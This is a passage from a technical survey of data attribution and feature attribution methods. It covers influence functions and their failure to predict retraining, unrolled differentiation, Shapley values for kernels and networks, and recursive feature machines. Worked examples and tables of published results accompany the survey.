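According to Bae and colleagues, Basu and co-workers reported in 2020 that influence functions in deep networks often failed to predict the result of retraining. They called the estimates "fragile" and "erroneous", with accuracy that depended heavily on width, depth, weight decay and the test example. Other researchers began judging influence functions by indirect tests, such as how many deliberately mislabelled examples the functions could detect.

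Bae and colleagues instead divided the difference between the estimate and the result of retraining into five parts. The warm-start gap is the difference between training from the initial weights and continuing from the trained ones, as in the two-valley example. The proximity gap comes from damping. The non-convergence gap arises because training usually stops before converging, so a retrained network also differs because it has trained for longer. The last two are the linearisation error from step 4 and the solver error from computing the inverse only approximately.

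They measured each part on networks ranging from small perceptrons to a two-layer transformer. The first three parts dominated in every network. In the transformer, which was trained for only ten epochs, non-convergence contributed most. Linearisation error fell as networks became wider, which is consistent with wider networks being closer to the lazy regime.

The first three parts are not errors of calculation. They are differences between two questions, and Bae and colleagues wrote down the question that influence functions do answer. Their proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is, up to scaling, the θ that minimises

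Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θ\*)) − ℓₖ(θ) + (μ/2)‖θ − θ\*‖².

Here Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence of the loss, which for squared error is the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The first term keeps predictions on the training data close to their old values, the second raises the loss on example k, and the third keeps the weights close to their trained values. Without the second term, the trained weights are optimal, even if training stopped early. For squared error, the first two terms together push the prediction on example k away from its label in proportion to the residual. An example that the network fits exactly therefore has no effect, and its representer coefficient is also zero.

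The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three kinds of measured change in test loss, for networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Continuing from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
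| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network had only 20 deletions, so the first two columns are noisy. Rank correlations for full retraining were all between −0.08 and 0.12, which suggests that a few outliers produced the −0.55 and the 0.45. The values in the PBRF column are high enough that the small sample doesn't put them in doubt.

The PBRF may be enough for someone looking for mislabelled examples, and Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions are of this kind. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model would have behaved the same without a certain document needs to predict the result of retraining, so the low correlations in the first column still matter.

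In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues showed that a local guarantee for influence functions does not require convexity. If the Hessian at a stationary point is invertible, a slightly changed loss has a stationary point nearby, and the influence function gives the direction to it. If the original point is a strict local minimum, so is the new one. The theorem does not guarantee that retraining will reach the new point.

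They also bounded how far two training runs can separate when one uses a loss perturbed by a small amount ε. Under smoothness conditions, the distance between the weights is at most

CεS(1 + exp(2AS)),

where S is the sum of the learning rates so far and A and C are constants of the problem. An exponential bound might be far too pessimistic, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the separation. They trained pairs of BERT language models and of ResNet image networks with the same data order, changing only the weight on 16 examples. The weights did separate exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, the logarithm of the distance rose by 30 to 130 for each unit of S. Even at the lower rate, an increase of 0.1 in S multiplies the distance by about 20.

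For BERT, influence scores correlated well with actual loss changes after a few steps of further training, but the correlation then fell and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never high. Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence functions can predict the effect of a short period of fine-tuning on changed data, but not of retraining from scratch. They used short fine-tuning to try to correct wrong predictions, relabelling influential examples and training for at most 50 more steps. On BERT, this worked much better than using random examples with the same label, but on the ResNet it raised the success rate by only about 2 percent.

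### Differentiating through one training run

A more direct repair is to differentiate the training procedure itself. Let rₜ be the derivative of the weights at step t with respect to δ, the amount of example k removed. For stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η,

rₜ₊₁ = (I − η∇²Lₜ)rₜ + η∇ℓₖ,

where Lₜ is the loss on the batch at step t and the last term appears only if the batch contains example k. Each appearance of the example adds a push, and every later step shrinks or amplifies the earlier pushes according to the curvature. This is unrolled differentiation. It requires neither an invertible Hessian nor a completed run. TracIn, an earlier method that adds up gradient products along the run, leaves out the curvature term, as Schioppa and colleagues pointed out.

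The recursion must run separately for each training example. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead passes the derivative of the loss on one test example backwards through every training step, which gives the exact derivative with respect to the weights of all the training examples at once. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the algorithm recomputes many of them from a few saved ones.

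The counterfactual is a training run with the same initial weights and data order, but without the chosen examples. Every other example is used at its usual step. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. Fixing the seed removes the differences between runs that do not come from the data. No attribution method could predict those differences for an individual run.

To test the forecasts, they deleted random subsets of the training data and retrained. They then computed the linear datamodelling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses across subsets. With 1 percent of the data removed, the score was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where existing methods reached about 0.25. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, it was 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also close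 to the actual losses in absolute size, which rank correlation does not measure.

These scores are the best evidence so far that a network's response to missing data can be predicted without retraining. However, accuracy fell as the share of deleted data grew towards 20 percent. The deletions were also random, so the scores do not directly measure accuracy for a subset chosen because it seems important. Making predictions for each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once.

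The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only a little. Many standard procedures are not smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom adjust them. One simple adjustment is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The derivative then omits the data's effect during those steps, which may include shaping early features.

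An exact derivative still describes only small changes. In the two-valley example, if training follows the gradient continuously from θ = 0, the weight reaches 0.158 after half a unit of time. The derivative through the run predicts that removing the example would shift the weight by −0.31, and the actual shift is −0.32. If training continues to the minimum, the derivative converges to the influence function's value and predicts a shift of −0.024, but the actual shift is about −2. By then the two runs are in different valleys, and the derivative contains information only about the slope within one of them.

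### Changes in the distribution over runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) considers how removing an example changes the distribution of a model's output across random seeds, rather than the output for one fixed seed. It defines influence as a difference between the distributions with and without the example. This can be the difference in their means or variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

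Which example counts as most influential can depend on whether influence is measured by the change in the average prediction or in the distribution of predictions across retrained models. In a small regression task, removing one point shifted the average most, but removing its neighbour changed the distribution most, because the retrained models then disagreed sharply with one another. In an MNIST experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues selected examples whose removal should reduce the variance between runs without changing the mean much, and retraining confirmed this.

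The rest of their evidence from actual retraining compares distances between distributions. On a regression task predicting the strength of concrete, the distribution predicted by unrolled differentiation was closer to that of the retrained networks than the original distribution was. They also interpret the fragility results differently. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution so little that a handful of retraining runs mostly measures noise, so even a perfect method would produce a low correlation. This can explain low scores where the seed varied, but not the separation that Schioppa and colleagues observed with the data order held fixed.

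Influence functions are a limiting case of this recursion. If rₜ stops changing under a constant Hessian, the recursion gives ∇²L·r = ∇ℓₖ, which is step 2 of the original derivation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for nonconvex losses. When the learning rate decays suitably and a run converges to a local minimum, its unrolled derivative converges to the influence function plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat. Among other conditions, gradient descent must converge fast enough near the minima, and the gradient of the removed example must have no component along the flat directions. On the concrete task, the two kinds of prediction reached a correlation of about 90 percent with each other late in training, but this doesn't measure how well either predicts the result of retraining.

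Averaging the influence function's predictions over seeds still misses the jumps between valleys. Suppose the starting weight in the two-valley example is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Removing the example moves the point that divides the two valleys from −0.025 to 0.025, so 2.5 percent of the runs change valleys. The average final weight falls by 0.075, but applying the influence function to each run predicts an average fall of only 0.025. The few runs that change valleys account for two thirds of the actual fall. Another theorem by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, for models concentrated at the global minima of the loss, excludes such cases by assuming that the removed example has the same loss at every global minimum.

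### Sampling around the trained weights

Bayesian influence functions avoid the Hessian by replacing a single setting of the weights with a distribution. Give each setting a probability proportional to exp(−L(θ)), times a prior. Removing a fraction δ of example k multiplies this by exp(δℓₖ(θ)). Differentiating the average of any quantity φ at δ = 0 then gives

d E[φ]/dδ = Cov(ℓₖ, φ).

Removing example k will raise the average test loss if weight changes that raise the loss on example k also tend to raise the loss on a test example. For the line through the origin with a flat prior, the covariance between ℓ₃ and the slope is −0.077, the same value the influence function gives. In a network with flat directions, the covariance can exist even when the Hessian has no inverse.

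Sampling from the full distribution is infeasible for large networks. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore add a Gaussian pull towards the trained weights and sample nearby weights by taking gradient steps with added noise. The counterfactual is then how the average loss over this neighbourhood changes when an example receives less weight. It involves no retraining, but it depends on the strength of the pull and the amount of noise, and there is no rigorous rule for choosing either. If the pull keeps the samples in one valley of the loss, the method cannot detect whether removing an example would move the network to another valley.

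Kreer and colleagues tested the scores by retraining a ResNet-9 on random subsets of CIFAR-10. Their method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to influence functions that simplifies the Hessian layer by layer. It was slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones, where the gap was within the margin of error. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, it did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling. On the largest Pythia models it was about a hundred times faster, but they didn't test its accuracy there because retraining would have taken too much computation.

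### When a poor estimate still finds the right examples

Many uses of attribution need only a list of the most influential examples. TRAK, a widely used method, estimates influence with little compute in three steps. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the trained weights, compresses the gradients by a random projection, and applies an approximate leave-one-out formula with 1 minus a leverage in the denominator, as in ridge regression. *Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings* (Tong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error of each step.

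Suppose n examples come from a model with true weights β\*, and the number of inputs, the number of weights d and n are all large. Ignoring slowly growing factors, removing an example changes the prediction at that same example by up to about ‖β\*‖²/n, and at an unrelated input by at most about ‖β\*‖/n. In both cases, the linear approximation's error can be as large as the influence itself, so the estimated values are unreliable. But the estimates of large influences stay on the larger scale, so TRAK can still distinguish them from the small ones. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error.

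The projection can destroy this separation. Compressing d gradient entries to k shrinks the large influences to roughly k/d of their original size but the small ones only to √(k/d), so k must be much larger than d/‖β\*‖² to preserve the separation. In a simulation by Tong and colleagues with d = 200 and ‖β\*‖² = 100, that threshold is only 2, yet little separation remained at k = 50. The condition describes how k must scale with d and ‖β\*‖², but it is a poor guide to how large k must be in a given problem.

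The proofs cover two extremes, a test input identical to the training example and one independent of it, but don't establish the order of the cases in between. The counterfactual is the exact minimiser of the loss without the example. The theory assumes a well-behaved Hessian around the minimum. It doesn't include random seeds, because Tong and colleagues omit TRAK's averaging over several trained models.

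Their test on real images used logistic regression on the pixels of shrunken CIFAR-10 pictures, without the projection. Estimates from the linear approximation had a correlation of 0.92 with true leave-one-out changes. They correctly identified the example with the largest positive influence for 68 of 100 test images. For groups of the top 3 to 50 examples, they recovered about 70 to 78 percent of the true group, but they never gave the exact order of the top five. The features were again fixed, so the result is weak evidence about deep networks. In Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments on deep networks, the correlation between TRAK's estimates and the results of retraining stayed below 0.4, and Kreer and colleagues found TRAK consistently less accurate than both EK-FAC and their own method.

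## Dividing credit among the inputs

Feature attribution explains a prediction in terms of the input rather than the training data. For a predicted house price, it might credit floor area with 80,000 euros and distance from the centre with −30,000 euros. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a common rule for dividing the credit.

### The Shapley value

Start with no inputs and add them one at a time in some order. Each addition changes the output, and an input's Shapley value is the change it causes, averaged over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when the model has only the inputs in S, the credit of input i out of d is

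φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where S runs over all sets that do not contain i. The weight in brackets is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Whatever order the inputs are added in, the changes in v add up to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs), so the credits do too. This is true of any function, including a neural network. The credits are also linear, meaning that the credits for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' credits. But the formula needs v for every subset, and there are about a million subsets of 20 inputs and 10¹⁵ of 50. A proof that the credits add up doesn't guarantee that anyone can compute them exactly, or that a retrained model would give the same credits.

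Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so Shapley values need a definition of v(S), the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. Baseline Shapley values fill the gaps from one reference input, such as a typical house. Interventional values average the output over many background inputs, and conditional values average only over inputs that agree with the known ones. Suppose a model outputs x₁, and a second input x₂ always equals x₁. Interventional values give all the credit to x₁, while conditional values give half to x₂, although the model never uses it.

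### Exact credits for product kernels

A kernel machine's prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each training example. Many common kernels are products with one factor per input. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is the product of exp(−(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²/2σ²) over all inputs j. Because credits are linear, we can compute them for each training example separately and add them up.

In *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) remove an input by setting its factor to 1. For one training example with weight 1 and kernel factors 0.5 and 0.8, the value is 1 with no inputs, 0.5 with the first, 0.8 with the second and 0.4 with both. Adding the first input changes the value by −0.5 if it comes first and by −0.4 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, −0.45. The second input changes the value by −0.2 or −0.1, so its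 credit is −0.15. The two credits add up to the total change of −0.6.

The PKeX-Shapley algorithm avoids going through the subsets one by one. The Shapley weight depends only on the size of a subset, so the algorithm needs only the sum of the products over all subsets of each size. If the factors are u₁, u₂ and so on, these sums are the coefficients of the polynomial (1 + u₁s)(1 + u₂s)…, which a computer can multiply out one bracket at a time. Computing all d credits for n training examples takes time proportional to d²n.

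A later algorithm, by Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, turns the sum over subsets into an integral:

φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) ∫₀¹ Πⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − t + t·uⱼ) dt.

The product is the expected value when each other input is present with probability t, and averaging over t reproduces the Shapley weights. In the example, the average of 1 − 0.2t is 0.9, so φ₁ is again −0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45. The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1, so evaluating it at d/2 well-chosen points (rounded up) gives the exact integral. If a small error is acceptable, the algorithm calculates in advance how many points are enough.

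The table gives the median time in seconds to explain one prediction of a Gaussian-kernel ridge regression on the same processor. QuadraSHAP needed only five or six points to guarantee an error of at most 10⁻⁶.

| Number of inputs | PKeX-Shapley | QuadraSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.171 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 17.5 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 79.4 | 0.055 |
| 2,000 | over 300 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 | over 300 | 0.296 |

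The guarantee covers the integration error but not rounding in the computer's arithmetic. It also takes the definition of a missing input as given. When floor area is missing, setting its Gaussian factor to 1 for every training example assumes that the house has the same floor area as every past sale, which is impossible if those areas differ. QuadraSHAP can use a reference input instead. If the reference input's factors are 0.9 and 0.4, the two credits in the example become −0.24 and 0.28. The second input's credit is now positive, although the model and the house are unchanged.

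### Why networks are hard

No comparable shortcut works for all neural networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) collects and extends hardness results for feed-forward networks with sigmoid units and recurrent networks with ReLU units and a yes-or-no output, both with discrete inputs. Computing exact baseline values is hard for both kinds of network. Interventional values are also hard to compute, whether the background inputs are independent, come from a finite dataset or follow a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state generates the inputs one after another. Conditional values are hard to compute for independent inputs and hidden Markov models, but the paper lists no result for finite datasets.

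The hardness proof for baseline values uses weighted voting. Suppose three voters have 3, 3 and 1 votes. If a motion needs 4 votes, the small voter can be decisive, and all three have a Shapley value of 1/3. If it needs 6, the small voter never matters, and the values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. With many voters, deciding whether a given voter ever matters is a known hard problem. A network can compute the result of the vote, with an input of 1 for each voter in favour and a reference input of all zeros. An efficient algorithm for exact credits would therefore also solve the voting problem.

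A single steep sigmoid unit can imitate such a vote, so the difficulty does not come from learning features. Logistic regression has fixed features and a convex loss, yet Mohammadi, Reznikov and their co-authors cite a 2022 proof that exact Shapley values for its predicted probability are hard to compute even when inputs are independent. QuadraSHAP computes them quickly for the model's odds, which are a product with one factor per input. The difficulty depends on the function the model computes, so freezing a network's weights would leave the problem just as hard.

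These are worst-case results. Some networks may have a structure that makes the calculation easy, and with 20 inputs a computer can try every subset. Averaging over a random sample of input orders also gives an estimate with a statistical margin of error. Halving that margin takes about four times as many samples.

### Credits after retraining

Retraining kernel ridge regression on the same data returns the same function and therefore the same credits, but retraining a network may not. In the one-unit network with a penalty of 0.1(a² + w²), the output at x = 1 is 0.9 after a positive start and 0 after a negative one. Relative to a reference input of 0, the only input therefore receives a credit of 0.9 in one run and 0 in the other. In both runs the credits are exact and add up to the change in output from the reference.

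Even with fixed features, the credit each input receives can depend on the initial weights if the loss has more than one minimum. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the training data and the label is x₁. The linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so it goes from (0.6, 0) to (0.8, 0.2) and from (0, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.8). At x₁ = x₂ = 1, with zero as the reference, each input's credit equals its final weight. Adding a ridge penalty makes the minimum unique and splits the weight evenly.

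Differences between explanations can also come from the explanation method, since many methods use random sampling. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, tested the two sources separately in two experiments. In the first, she trained recurrent networks to predict from click data whether students would pass an online course, using five model seeds for each of four courses, and explained the predictions for 100 students per course. In the second, she kept the best model for each course and reran only the explainer with five seeds.

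Changing the model's seed altered the importance scores much more than changing the explainer's seed, which made almost no difference in two of the courses. In one course, time spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 in one model and 0.00 in another, although the five models were about equally accurate. The explainer searched for small input changes that would alter the prediction, so the experiment is not direct evidence about Shapley values. Varying the two seeds separately would also suit sparse autoencoders, whose learned features can depend on their own seed.

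Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that instability is unavoidable when inputs are correlated. They show that no ranking of inputs by overall importance can match the order of each model's own credits, stay the same across retrained models and contain no ties all at once. The proof assumes that for any two inputs in a correlated group, one model gives more credit to the first and another gives more to the second. A single ranking without ties must then disagree with one of the models.

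This argument is valid for any kind of model, but its assumption already includes the instability. To show that the assumption must hold, Caraker and colleagues require the data and the training algorithm to treat the correlated inputs interchangeably. They also need exact ties in credit to have probability zero, and they call their argument for this informal. They accept an exception for any procedure that always produces the same model, which covers ridge regression rerun on the same data. On a new sample, however, ridge regression can reverse the order of two equally important inputs by chance.

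Caraker and colleagues' main numerical result applies to gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. If two inputs have correlation ρ, the favoured one should receive 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other. The derivation assumes that credit is proportional to how often the trees use an input. At ρ = 0.9 the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26, but in their simulations the trees used the favoured input only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, depending on tree depth. A proof assistant has checked much of the mathematics, but it cannot test whether the assumptions hold for real trees. For neural networks, they give no formula, and their result assumes that training picks out a dominant input in each correlated group.

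Their experiments show that rankings can change in practice. They trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, changing only the seed and keeping the training and test data fixed. Of the 435 pairs of inputs, 102 changed order in more than 10 percent of comparisons between models. In another experiment, where the data split also varied, two measures of cell nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order 48 percent of the time. High correlation does not always make a ranking unstable, though. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, and it changed order only 2 percent of the time.

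Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties where the order remains unclear. The two measures of nucleus size still changed order 30 percent of the time when their scores were averaged over 25 models. They never changed order when the scores were averaged over 50, but only 50 models were available, so these averages were presumably all the same. An average is also of limited use to someone who needs an explanation of the one model that rejected their loan application.

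### Smoothed gradients describe a smoothed function

For images, the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel is an explanation that takes less computation. Gradient maps of ReLU networks often look grainy, so many tools smooth them. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the image. With Gaussian noise, this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the network's function. For the function |x|, the gradient at x = 0.1 is 1, but averaging over noise with standard deviation 1 reduces it to about 0.08. The smoothed value accurately describes the blurred function, but not how |x| responds to a small change at x = 0.1.

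In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off through the frequencies in a function, where high frequencies correspond to abrupt changes. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the original and smoothed functions, summed over the data, so the plain gradient has a gap of zero. For data such as images, in which neighbouring inputs are similar, one theorem links the graininess of the gradient map to abrupt changes in the network's function. They also show that replacing ReLU with a smoothed version reduces the high frequencies in the trained function.

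The proof of the second result shows that a smoother activation gives a smoother kernel, so it relies on treating the network as a kernel method. Mehrpanah and colleagues advise caution where this approach is known to be misleading, for instance about the effect of depth. Their experiments tested whether the prediction also holds for ordinary trained networks. On all four image datasets, with ten seeds each, smoother activations gave smoother gradient maps on average.

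In a convolutional ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a set of photographs, the plain gradient map had an average frequency of 0.390, in arbitrary units. SmoothGrad reduced it to 0.286. A network trained with a smoother activation had an average frequency of 0.202 without gradient smoothing. Its maps can therefore be clearer with no explanation gap, but they do not explain the ReLU network. For the other methods, Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap from the change in average frequency. Two quite different maps can have the same average frequency, so a small change does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

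### Equal credits, opposite behaviour

Even exact, stable credits may not give users the information they want. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) consider methods whose credits are linear and add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. Shapley values qualify, as do integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference input. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, such credits can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input. Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that the two properties cannot coexist, but Shapley values have both.

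An input's credit does not determine whether a small increase in that input raises or lowers the output. For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = 4·ReLU(x) − 6·ReLU(x − ½). Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with 0 as the reference, the input receives a credit of 1 from both at x = 1. But a small increase in x from 1 raises f and lowers g. A test that uses only the credit must give the same answer for both functions, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

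The theorem does not rule out other ways to answer the question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then evaluating the model directly. In the example, one evaluation at x = 1.01 gives 1.01 for f and 0.98 for g, which settles whether a small increase in x raises the output. With many inputs, the number of evaluations needed depends on the task, and a few can miss unusual behaviour between the tested points.

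This limit also applies to models with fixed features. A Gaussian-kernel machine can approximate both f and g as closely as one likes, so the inputs can receive nearly equal credits in two such machines whose outputs move in opposite directions.

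## Kernel machines that learn their features

A fixed kernel measures the similarity between examples in a way chosen before training. If a house-price model weights all inputs equally, a useless input such as the house number distorts every comparison between houses. A recursive feature machine (RFM) learns from the data how much weight to give each input, or combination of inputs, but still computes its predictions by kernel regression. RFMs therefore lie between kernel methods with fixed features and neural networks, and some guarantees that fail for neural networks still hold for RFMs.

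### Fit, measure the gradients, fit again

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Feature learning in neural networks and kernel machines that recursively learn features*, replaced the usual distance between two inputs with

‖x − z‖²_M = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z),

where the metric M is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The algorithm starts from M = I, which gives the ordinary distance, and repeats three steps:

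1. Fit kernel regression with the current M to get a predictor f.
2. Compute the gradient of f with respect to the input at each training point, and form the average gradient outer product (AGOP), (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
3. Use the AGOP as the new M. Some versions take its square root or add a small multiple of the identity matrix.

For a unit vector v, vᵀ(AGOP)v is the average squared slope of f in the direction v. Directions in which the prediction changes steeply therefore get more weight in the next round.

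Each fit is a convex problem with a closed-form solution. With a ridge penalty and a fixed M, the exact sum over training examples and the exact leave-one-out formula both apply. But M depends on the labels through the earlier fits, so removing an example also changes M, and the leave-one-out formula doesn't account for that change. A network with frozen hidden layers has the same problem.

The loop as a whole is not convex in general, and its result can depend on the starting metric. If M gives a direction zero weight, f cannot vary along it, so the AGOP is also zero there and the direction's weight stays zero. For example, if the label is x₂, the loop can learn it when started from I but not when started from diag(1, 0). Runs usually start from I and no step is random, so two such runs on the same data return the same machine.

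### What the AGOP can identify

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal inputs. The function x₁² has gradient (2x₁, 0), and the average of 4x₁² is 4, so the AGOP is diag(4, 0). It identifies x₁ as the only relevant direction, and the new distance ignores x₂.

The function x₁² + x₂² has the gradient (2x₁, 2x₂). The off-diagonal entries of the gradient's outer product average to zero, and the AGOP is 4I. If there were a third, irrelevant input, the AGOP would be diag(4, 4, 0). This identifies the relevant plane but no preferred axes within it, because all directions in the plane have the same eigenvalue. The function 2x₁x₂ behaves quite differently but also has the AGOP 4I.

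Even distinct eigenvalues do not guarantee meaningful axes. For x₁³ + x₂³, the diagonal entries are 27 and the off-diagonal entries are 9, so the eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 36, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 18. Features named after these eigenvectors would be the sum and difference of the inputs, even though the function treats the two inputs separately.

### Finding the directions before learning the function

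Suppose a label depends on d inputs only through r weighted sums of them, so that y = h(Ux) + noise. The rows of U are r orthonormal directions, which span the relevant subspace, and r is much smaller than d. This is a multi-index model. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, proved that the AGOP of a single kernel ridge fit can recover the subspace, even if the fit itself predicts poorly. Their main assumptions are:

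- The inputs are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability.
- h is a polynomial, and its degree and r stay fixed as d grows.
- The kernel depends only on the inner product of the two inputs and is sufficiently smooth.
- The part of h of degree at most p already varies in all r directions.
- No single input carries too much of the subspace.
- The number of examples is n = d^(p+δ), for some δ between 0 and 1.

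Then, as d grows, the largest angle between the relevant subspace and the span of the AGOP's top r eigenvectors tends to zero in probability.

One of their test functions has a single direction and h(z) = z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24. The linear term alone is enough to identify the direction, so p = 1. With d = 100 and δ = 0.5, n is 1,000. Kernel ridge regression needs on the order of d⁴ examples, or 100 million, to predict accurately. These figures only indicate the scale, because the theorem describes the limit of large d. In experiments with d = 100, Zhu and colleagues found that the angle became small while the test error was still large. Repeating the loop for five rounds reduced both substantially.

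The fifth assumption limits the proof's use for interpretability. The proof covers relevant directions that mix many inputs, but not a direction that is a single input, such as floor area, because the subspace is then as concentrated as it can be. Zhu and colleagues also tested directions that mix only about four of 100 inputs, and they take their experiments as a sign that recovery works more broadly than they could prove.

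The proof covers the first fit and the first change of metric, which stretches the relevant directions and leaves the others at their old scale. The claim that the second fit then learns higher-degree terms is a conjecture. The theorem recovers only the subspace, not the axes within it, for the reason the example with 4I shows.

### Repeating the loop

Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, analysed the full loop for linear predictors f(x) = Fx. A linear predictor has the same gradient everywhere, so its AGOP is FᵀF, and they set M = (FᵀF + εI)^(1/2) after each ridge fit. With ε > 0, M keeps some weight on every direction. On any dataset, this loop converges to the unique minimum of a strictly convex function, the squared error plus λ times the trace of (FᵀF + εI)^(1/2). The second term favours predictors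 that use few directions. They take the convergence result from earlier work on reweighted least squares and add a description of each step towards the minimum.

With unlimited data whose inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the first update finds the relevant subspace exactly. Later rounds change only the weights of its directions. If the true strength of a direction is s and the current fit gives it strength f, the next fit gives it

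s·m/(m + λ), with m = √(f² + ε).

For λ = 0.3 and ε = 0.04, the first fit shrinks every direction to 77 percent of its true strength. A direction with s = 1 then ends at 0.71, while one with s = 0.2 ends at 0.084, or 42 percent of its true strength. So the loop shrinks weak directions much more than ordinary ridge regression does.

With n examples, the learned features stay within a constant times √(d/n) of this ideal path with high probability. The bound holds for all rounds at once, even though every round reuses the same data. Two machines trained on separate samples from the same source therefore learn features that differ by at most twice that amount. No comparable bound holds for networks in general, because the one-unit network can learn opposite features from the same data.

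The proof assumes that the true function is linear with bounded rank and that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. Cheng and colleagues also ran the loop on about a billion examples each of web text and gene-expression data, which do not meet these conditions. The distance from the result of a run on much more data still fell roughly as 1/√n. They leave the nonlinear case open.

A nonlinear RFM can be far more sensitive to its data. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) trained RFMs with a Gaussian kernel to add two numbers modulo 61. The training set contained all 3,660 ordered pairs of different numbers, and the test set contained the 61 pairs of a number with itself. Test accuracy was 0 percent, but it rose to 98 percent when they moved one random training pair to the test set.

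The original training set was symmetric, because it contained (b, a) whenever it contained (a, b). Moving both orders of a pair together preserved the symmetry, and accuracy stayed near zero. This is an experimental finding without a proof, but it shows that leave-one-out effects can be large even with closed-form fits and a fixed starting point. The formula for fixed M does not account for such a change in the features.

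### One objective for features and predictions

An RFM alternates between two steps without, in general, minimising a stated function. Follain and Bach (2025), in *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation*, instead wrote down a single objective for both the kernel and the predictor. Their kernel averages over m learned directions wⱼ:

K(x, z) = (1/m) Σⱼ k(wⱼ·x, wⱼ·z).

Here k(a, b) is the smaller of |a| and |b| if a and b have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The objective is the sum of the squared error, the usual ridge penalty and a penalty on the directions. Depending on the direction penalty, training favours few inputs or few combinations of inputs. The algorithm alternates between an exact ridge fit and one gradient-based step on the directions.

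This objective is not convex in the directions. With one input, w = 1 and w = −1 give the same kernel, but their midpoint, w = 0, gives a kernel that is zero everywhere. Averaging the two kernels instead of the two directions avoids the problem. If the penalty is the average length of the wⱼ, the simplest choice, the objective is convex in the distribution of directions. Earlier theory suggests that training then reaches the global minimum with very many directions and very small steps. Follain and Bach could not apply that theory formally because their kernel is not differentiable at w = 0.

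The expected error of the global minimiser provably approaches the lowest possible error at a rate of min(√(d/n), n^(−1/6)), up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes the simplest penalty and ignores optimisation error. It therefore does not cover the penalties designed to select inputs or features, which worked better in practice and which someone looking for interpretable features would choose.

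### From the AGOP to a network's weights

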